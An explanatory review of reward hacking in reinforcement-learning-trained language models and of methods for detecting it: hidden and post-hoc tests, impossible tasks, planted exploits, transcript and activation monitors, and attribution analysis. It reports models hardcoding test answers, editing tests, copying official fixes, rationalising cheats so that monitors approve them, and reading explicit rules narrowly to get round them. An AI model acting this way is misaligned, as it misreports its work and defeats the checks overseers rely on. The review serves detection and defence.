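Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever an agent did in its successful attempts, including habits that are useful in other tasks. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that training may teach models to be persistent, to try unlikely ideas when nothing better is available, and perhaps to think about how they are evaluated. These habits help with honest work as well as hacking. If the grader makes mistakes on some training tasks, training also rewards hacks directly, and the model may then use them on new tasks.

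*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, training can reinforce a trick specific to that environment up to 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 environments, training can reinforce that trick at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce a general strategy, such as "work out what the grader checks and satisfy it", up to 10,000 times.

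The same count favours honest general strategies, such as understanding the request and carrying it out well. Both strategies earn the same reward where the grader is accurate. As with the stars and moons, only situations where the two lead to different behaviour can show which one a model has learned.

Højmark and colleagues (2026) created such situations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by teaching versions of o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself had strengthened the tendency to seek reward. The result comes from a single run, and released models also go through safety training, which may change it.

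Learning to cheat on code can also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' goals and tried to sabotage code. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

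One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour no longer followed. What a model learns from a hack therefore seems to depend on whether it treats the hack as a violation. The team had itself given the model the information about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result.

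Cheating might also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which worked alongside planted teammates. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. An honest agent could fail that test or stop and report it, so any agent that passed it had cheated.

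### Does deliberate cheating fit the sharp-corner picture?

Suppose a program should multiply two whole numbers, and the only test is 7 × 8. A model that can multiply correctly still writes code that returns 56 for this input and 0 for every other. Whether this counts as a sharp corner depends on whether the term describes the score or the model.

The example fits the description of a sharp corner well if that description is about the score. The program is right for one input and wrong for nearly all the inputs around it, much like a spike on an otherwise poor surface. The grader gives it full marks although it is almost worthless. The model's understanding explains how it found the exploit so quickly, but doesn't change the exploit's shape. Adding a second test, such as 7 × 9, would expose the exploit.

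If the sharp corners are meant to be in the model's decision surface, this example fits badly. Unlike KataGo, which lost because its network misjudged the position, a model that describes its own method as cheating hasn't misjudged the task. It has learned a strategy that works on many tasks regardless of their details, which is closer to a broad plateau than to a spike. Adding a second test would stop this program, but the model could special-case that test too, or look for another weakness.

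The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when developers close a loophole. Closing it should end the cheating if the loophole was an isolated error, but a model that has learned a general strategy should try something else. The agents in Gui's experiment kept searching in new places even though every route was closed, which supports the second prediction. But each search took little effort, so the result doesn't show whether they would persist if cheating carried a penalty.

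## Detecting unintended solutions by testing and monitoring

An unintended solution earns a high score by definition, so nobody can recognise it from the score alone. If a grader accepts 90 of 100 answers, all 90 may be correct, or 50 may be correct and 40 may be exploits, and the training record looks the same either way. In the simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of accepted answers kept rising while the share of correct ones eventually fell, and the same training record could fit several different patterns of correctness over time. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as results from a different test, a log of the files an agent opens, or a reader's check of the work.

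Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly, which isn't possible in most real projects. The model learned to pad its answers. Its proxy score finished at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes.

### Tests the agent has not seen

The most direct check is to test the network under conditions where the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. An example is showing a moon in the top right corner to the network that classified stars and moons by location. Random tests and random noise are weaker checks because they can easily miss a rare disagreement.

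In programming, designers can hide some of the tests from the agent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests check whether a query can join two tables, group rows or filter the groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The measure is

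Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points between its two pass rates. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference solution passes both sets.

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line program that looked up the test inputs in a table.

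The gap also includes honest failures. An agent that writes every feature but can't get them to work together may have the same gap as one that memorises the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could mean that they cheat more or are simply worse at building large programs.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with human review on 154 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, with 30% of each problem's tests hidden, up to ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, six solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Of these six, one contained hardcoded answers, three used heuristics that didn't solve the problem in general, and two were legitimate attempts. Three more heuristic solutions passed all the hidden tests. Two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions failed even the visible tests, so checking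 only the solutions that passed would have missed them.

### Tests written after the solution

Hidden tests cover only the failures that their designer thought of in advance. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new tests for each solution after it has passed. An AI auditor lists the requirements in the task description, reads the solution and writes tests for the requirements it may violate. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the agent's solution fails it. A second AI then checks that the task description requires the behaviour being tested.

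The method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing solutions from five coding benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One rejected solution was for a task that required a compressed file smaller than another file. The agent cut off the end of the compressed data to make it one byte shorter. This destroyed the file, but it still passed the official test, which compared only the sizes.

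Seeing the solution helped TestJack find many more failures. On three of the benchmarks, an existing method that strengthens the tests in advance found only 9.9% of the failures that the full audit found. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few solutions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest, found 72.4% of those failures at 15.4% of the cost. However, about half of the solutions it rejected had passed the full audit.

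The 34.4% includes requirements that agents overlooked, so it isn't a rate of cheating. Even the number of solutions counted as wrong depends heavily on the standard of proof. TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing solutions on the DeepSWE benchmark. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 1,344 passing solutions from the same benchmark and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The two audits used different models and runs, but their raw findings were closer. In Rajan's audit, 542 solutions, or about 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Rajan excluded most of these because the audit required several AI reviewers to agree that the difference was an error.

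### Tasks that only cheating can pass

When a solution fails a hidden test, it can be hard to tell whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, so that no honest solution can pass. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so a test might require a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. The "conflicting" version adds a test that requires a different output for the same input. Because the instructions tell the agent to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, any solution that passes counts as cheating.

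Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. In other cases, a model created a value that counted as equal to any text, or a function that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time.

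On the puzzles, the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under a loose prompt and on 1% under a strict prompt to stop if a test was flawed. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it end the task and ask for human help lowered the rate further, to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

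Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance and kept them from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases for the tests they had read.

These rates measure how often a model cheats when an honest attempt is certain to fail. They are useful for comparing prompts and collecting definite examples of cheating, but they don't show how often the model cheats on tasks it could solve honestly.

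### Planted exploits

Another approach is to leave a known exploit within reach on an ordinary, solvable task and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does this with the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, in which agents program and administer systems by typing commands. It adds an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests. File watchers record every time an agent opens one of these files, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

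They ran five models on every task at five levels of warning, for a total of 2,225 runs. The first level had no warning. The general warning said that the environment might have a weakness that allows an unintended solution, and that the agent should avoid it. The leak warning said that the weakness might be an information leak. The fourth warning told the agent not to open files with solutions or tests, and the fifth told it not to read the "admin" folder. This table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

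| Model | No warning | General warning | Leak warning | "No solution or test files" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, the general warning cut the rate by about half, and naming the forbidden files brought it close to zero. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers can't name a weakness they don't know about.

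Gemini's rate rose by 12 points under the general warning. With fewer than 90 runs at each level, that rise could be chance, but the warning didn't produce the large drop seen in the other models. In one run, Gemini considered whether the reference solution was the weakness the warning referred to, and decided that copying from it was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2, which had already run the files in the folder, got around the most explicit instruction by reasoning that it prohibited reading the files but not running them.

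The rates are lower bounds on total cheating, because the watchers cover only the planted files. If an agent exploits another weakness in a task, the system records the run as honest. Such weaknesses probably exist, since *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits for 47 of the 89 tasks in the previous version of the benchmark, and the new version revised only 28 tasks.

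However, the watchers don't record why an agent opened a file. The folder's README describes the solutions and tests but doesn't forbid reading them, so an agent that got no warning might reasonably think it was allowed to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The figures in the first column are therefore weaker evidence of cheating than those in the last two, where the agent broke an explicit rule.

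Under the general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In half of the runs where an agent opened the files, it first did so in the first quarter of the run. The agents in Gui's experiment, by contrast, typically began honestly and searched for the official fix only when they got stuck. The difference may arise because an agent can see the planted folder as soon as it lists its files.

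### Why the rates disagree

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on the two earlier benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks.

The benchmarks put models in different situations. On *ImpossibleBench*, honest work always fails the tests, so the rate measures how often a model will write special cases to pass them. On *EvilGenie*, a capable model can solve many of the problems and has little to gain from cheating. Gabor and colleagues also saw hardcoding vary with solvability within *EvilGenie*. It was rare on the 145 unambiguous problems, at 0% to 2.1% depending on the agent, but rose to between 22% and 44% on nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules.

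The planted folder tests a different behavior, since the agent only has to open a file and may still write its own solution afterwards. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*. A model's rate of reward hacking therefore does not carry over from one test to another.

### Warnings that get lost

Even a warning that works at the start of a task may not last. When a long task fills the space available for a model's text, the software running the model typically has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks with three rules against cheating: no copying of the reference program, no internet access and no derived work. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about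 two after the tenth.

The agents could recover most other lost information by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the prompt. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it, but developers can't assume that a warning tested on short tasks will still work after hours. Storing the rules in a file or repeating them after each summary might help.

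### Letting another model read the transcript

A transcript contains an agent's actions and often its reasoning, so it can show cheating that the final result doesn't. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, and developers therefore give the job to another language model. (Some monitors examine a network's internal activations instead.)

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public data sets of reward hacking and tested six inexpensive models as detectors. The tests used 5,021 transcripts from six of the data sets, and about half of the transcripts contained a hack. Each detector gave every transcript a probability of hacking from 0 to 100.

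The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen transcript with a hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The 79% in the two-hospital example was also an AUROC. The AUROC doesn't depend on where developers set the alarm threshold, but accuracy and the false-positive rate do. In this table the threshold is 50.

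| Detector | AUROC | Clean transcripts flagged | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, other transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, is missing because its developer withdrew it before the tests were complete.

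The four strongest detectors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two data sets of multi-turn tool use, in which an agent takes many steps and runs commands, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. These transcripts most resemble the work of real coding agents, so the pooled AUROC probably overstates how well the detectors would work on such agents. Quan and colleagues don't attribute the drop to tool use alone, because the two data sets also differ from the others in length, types of hack and labelling.

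*ImpossibleBench* found a similar difference. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Some agents gave justifications for their changes that the monitor accepted. One task was to stop using outdated setting names, but an altered test required the program to prefer the old name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described the result as backward compatibility, and the monitor approved it.

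Some of these weaknesses depend on what the monitor reads. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning from the transcripts, the AUROC of a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while that of Qwen 3.5 Flash, tested on a smaller set, fell from 0.977 to 0.950. They also trained the small model further on five of the six data sets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each data set. The training improved its performance on five of the held-out data sets but lowered its AUROC by 0.14 on the other.

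### When hacking is rare

Datasets built to test detectors contain far more hacking than ordinary work does. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to collect natural examples of hacking from AI agents doing research, but the agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The resulting benchmark has 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 in which the experimenters inserted the hacks.

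Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly every transcript is clean. Qwen 3.5 Flash flags 3.5% of clean transcripts, and its accuracy implies that it catches about 90% of hacks. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 transcripts if both rates stayed the same.

| Share of transcripts with a hack | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
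| 50% | 4,500 | 175 | 96% |
| 10% | 900 | 315 | 74% |
| 1% | 90 | 347 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 350 | 3% |

When 1% of runs involve hacking, about four out of five flagged runs are false alarms, so a developer who automatically penalized every flagged run would mostly penalize runs that involved no hacking.

The monitor is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read. A person who checks the 437 flagged transcripts finds 90 of the 100 hacks without reading the other 9,563. A second monitor with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged transcripts, would flag 81 of those hacks and about 12 of the false alarms. This assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes, but similar models reading the same text may well make the same ones.

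*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a procedure in which one model judges a passing run, a second tries to refute the verdict, and another decides if they disagree. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the AI judges' labels matched theirs on all 31.

The researchers applied this procedure to 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In most cases of cheating, the model copied the official fix from the project's version history.

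The recent decline doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models are more honest. The researchers didn't standardize access to the history and the internet across models, so some may have had fewer opportunities. The newer models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains only a little of the decline. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%.

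### Auditing the environment before training

Developers can search transcripts for cheating after it has happened. They can also check tasks for weaknesses before training a model on them, so that training doesn't reinforce wrong solutions.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Three AI models tried to cheat on each task without seeing the grader's code and found exploits in 22% of the tasks. These tasks often had several exploits, so blocking one would leave others open.

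Rajan's audit checks the exploits more strictly. An attacking model writes a patch meant to pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. If the patch passes, a script runs both the patch and the correct fix on the same inputs. The task counts as hackable only if the two behave differently. The table gives the results for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality.

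| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the correct fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the correct fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, so the large differences come from the attacker and the information it has. A low rate may only mean the attacker was weak. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can legitimately differ from the official fix on inputs the task doesn't cover.

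Running the patches was necessary because many supposed exploits actually fixed the bug. When the attacker could not see the official fix, 31% of its passing patches were that fix. Repairing a small bug may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

Rajan also examined the training data of a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which consisted of about 5,000 agent runs selected because their solutions passed the tests. Of 873 solutions from these runs, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a comparison with a second reviewer gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. One of the wrong solutions checked for the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a table.

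*BenchShield* (2026) combines inspection before a run with detailed records of the run. Inspection can reveal conditions that make an exploit possible, such as a grader that executes code in the agent's file when loading it. Only the records show whether an attempted exploit affected the score. Of the 456 runs examined, 314 contained reward hacking.

### Checking the repairs

Repairs to hackable tasks can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. Training on such tests would penalise good solutions. In one version of the procedure, an AI judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

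*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a case where replaying a recorded exploit was misleading. After the maintainers blocked access to a project's version history, the exploit stopped working. But the environment still contained another copy of the hidden test, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. To check a repair, developers therefore need to run new attempts as well as replay the old exploit, and confirm that at least one honest solution still passes.

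Some flaws will remain, and a more reliable check often takes too many resources to run on every training attempt. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proposes spending a limited checking budget first on groups of attempts in which few passed the ordinary tests. The policy update compares each attempt with its group's average, so if one of eight attempts passes, it gets a weight of 0.875, and if seven pass, each gets 0.125. A hack that is the only success in its group therefore has seven times as much influence as a hack among seven successes, so catching it matters more. In one coding environment, models trained this way were 6 to 12 points more accurate on new problems than models trained with two alternatives on the same budget.

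Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict how training would go wrong by auditing the verifier on its own and doing a short pilot run. Verifiers that were too generous led to padding, while those that checked only the final outcome soon gave almost every attempt the same reward, and the model stopped learning.

### Exploits nobody has imagined

Hidden tests, tests written for each solution and impossible tasks can expose an exploit nobody has imagined, because they check the result instead of looking for a particular trick. Planted exploits can't do this, because the watchers record only the files the designers chose. An attacking model can find new exploits, but only those it can generate.

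Rajan found another way to test graders for tasks that ask for scientific data. A script takes the correct output, damages it in known ways, such as shuffling the rows or replacing numbers with invalid values, and submits it to the grader. Five of 40 graders accepted damaged output. AI models attacking the graders had not found any of these five weaknesses. The method can detect careless grading but not a hidden copy of the answer.

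Transcript judges can in principle recognise any kind of cheating, but they may need a description of what to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which an agent had searched a project's version history and retrieved the official fix. The model called this a routine step, and identified the problem only after the team gave it a report describing the exploit.

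Their tool, Hodoscope, therefore leaves the judgement to people and helps them decide where to look. It splits each run into single actions, has a language model summarise the purpose of each action, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group of runs has many more actions than the others. The groups can be runs of different models on the same task, or runs of one model on different tasks.

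On Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite missing code, the map showed an unusual cluster of searches through version history by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The designers had left the original code in the history, a flaw nobody had reported before. After they removed the code, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. In tests on three collections of runs, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed case within about four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order.

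The method depends on differences between groups. If every model uses the same exploit, no area stands out. An exploit that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. Many unusual clusters reflect harmless differences in working style, so a person has to examine them.

Examples found this way can improve an AI judge, but not reliably. Adding six of them to the instructions raised the AUROC of GPT-4o mini, a weak judge, from 0.62 to 0.68. For the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, the examples lowered the share of hacks it caught from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-positive rate, perhaps because it focused on the examples and looked less for other kinds of cheating.

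## Detecting unintended solutions inside the network

Tests and transcripts can reveal a wrong rule only once it causes wrong or suspicious behaviour. Developers with access to a network's weights can also examine how it arrives at its answers, and sometimes find the wrong rule while the answers are still right. The methods below can point to a particular cue in the input or passage in the output, whereas the gradient norm can at most show that training has reached a steep region.

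### Tracing an answer back to pixels

Attribution methods divide a network's score among the parts of its input. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit i contributes the amount z_ij to unit j in the next layer, its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a score of 8 comes from two units that contributed 6 and 2. The first unit received 1 part from pixel A and 3 parts from pixel B, so 1.5 of its relevance goes to A and 4.5 to B. The second received equal parts from both, so 1 goes to each. Pixel A ends up with 2.5 and pixel B with 5.5, which add up to the original 8. Plotting these numbers over the picture produces a heatmap.

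*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps to examine classifiers trained on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One classifier, which was an older type and not a neural network, recognised horses well, but its heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network adapted to the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead.

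Studying thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so the team also developed a way to sort them. The method computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks them to a common size, groups similar ones, and looks for groups clearly separate from the rest. A person then inspects a few examples from each group. For horses, this produced four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

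The sorting also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the team had missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand. The network needs square pictures, so the software pads the edges of any that aren't square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers.

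Attribution also works on game-playing agents. A network that played a pinball video game better than people do ignored the flippers. It steered the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch forever. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few nudges.

A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant, but a person has to guess what feature of them the network uses. The cut-and-paste test with the tag is therefore better evidence than the heatmap that led to it.

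### Inherited shortcuts in pretrained models

A flaw in a large pretrained model can reach every application built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws with a version of relevance propagation that divides the similarity the model assigns to two images among pairs of features, one from each image.

Researchers used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The data combined 2,597 X-rays from an American health institute with 535 from a newer public collection. The classifier had an average accuracy of 88.6% over the two classes. It classified every image from the institute correctly, but in the newer collection it gave a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. In the examples the team examined, the attribution suggested that the model treated two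 COVID-19 images as similar because both had writing on them. The team did not need to know where the images came from to find this.

General-purpose models also relied on unintended features. CLIP, which was trained to match images to text, compared garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. Its accuracy on eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the team added a logo to every picture. On 16 kinds of fish, CLIP and two other pretrained models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people holding the fish. When the team kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins's from 83.1% to 75.6%.

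These drops are modest, so the models must also have used other features of the trucks and fish. In another case, attribution pointed Kauffmann and colleagues to a much more serious failure. A simple detector of factory defects, which measures how far a picture is from pictures of flawless products, depended partly on very fine image detail unrelated to the defects. When the team switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that smooths such detail away, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the picture quality had improved.

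### How little of a picture is enough

Another approach is to remove parts of the input until the network's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, start with a whole picture and try masking each pixel with the average colour. They mask the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, then repeat. The pixels that remain longest matter most to the answer, and a minimal group that still meets the threshold is called a sufficient input subset.

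The number of trials grows with the square of the number of pixels. A 300 by 300 pixel picture would need about 4 billion trials, so for large pictures the team uses the gradient to rank all the pixels at once and masks many of them at each step.

On CIFAR-10, the small photographs from the earlier experiments, networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, to be 99% confident. To a person, the remaining pixels look like scattered dots. Four people who tried to classify pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. A ResNet18 got 94.8% right, almost the same as with whole pictures.

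On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of each image to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were concentrated near the borders. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes this reliance on borders and suggests checking self-driving cars by finding the smallest set of pixels their networks need to recognize an object. If a tree branch is enough for the network to recognize a stop sign, the car may stop in the wrong place.

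Carter and colleagues call this failure overinterpretation. To test whether it only shows how networks behave on strange, mostly blank pictures, they trained new networks on nothing but the 5% remnants. A new ResNet18 classified the remnants of test pictures with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for one trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels. On ImageNet, networks trained on 10% of each picture reached 71.4%, while the original network reached about 77% on whole pictures. The remnants therefore contain patterns that predict the label throughout the data set, and in that sense the networks' reliance on them isn't a mistake.

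The retraining result may overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. A network that had processed the whole image selected which pixels to keep, so their positions could carry information about its prediction.

A sufficient subset also isn't necessarily what the network relies on when given the whole image. The two versions of the procedure found different sufficient subsets for the same CIFAR-10 networks. For one network, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the procedure broke ties. Subsets also transferred poorly between networks. A second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting parameters correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets.

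There is some evidence that overinterpretation does practical harm. Misclassified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger. It also raised a ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by one point. Adversarial training didn't eliminate the problem, since a robust network also had sufficient subsets that looked meaningless.

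### Measuring how early the reward is secure

Language models that reason in writing before they answer allow a different kind of test. If a model has found a loophole, it may not need its reasoning at all. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turn this into a method called TRACE:

1. Take a finished response and cut its reasoning off after a given percentage.
2. Add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
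3. For mathematics, draw five answers this way and average their reward.
4. Repeat for other percentages, plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose an honest model scores 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 when it keeps 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the curve of score against fraction of reasoning kept is about 0.28. A model that has copied a leaked answer might score 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 with 25% or more, for an area of about 0.98. The method flags a response if its area is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

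The team trained models on mathematics problems where the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another version, the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit both loopholes while still writing plausible reasoning. Some worked through the problem and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so a transcript monitor had almost nothing to detect.

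The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. On a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter transcript monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics problems leaked their answers, TRACE still scored above 0.8. A language model then compared problems with high and low areas and identified the problem number as the leak.

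The experimenters planted all of these loopholes, and the models were small. TRACE also depends on the exploit being easier than the task. The agents in Gui's experiment that searched a whole disk for the official fix worked hard at their shortcut, so cutting their reasoning short might have looked the same as interrupting an honest attempt. Transcript monitors do better in such cases, so the two methods complement each other. When the team disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to work it out in writing, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch it.

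### Reading activations as the code is written

Activation monitors read a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it generates a response. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, built one for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. For every token the model writes, the monitor joins the activations of layers 18 and 24 into one list, rescales it and computes a weighted sum, which is the token's suspicion score. The response's score is the average of its eight highest token scores, so hundreds of ordinary lines don't dilute the effect of a short passage of cheating.

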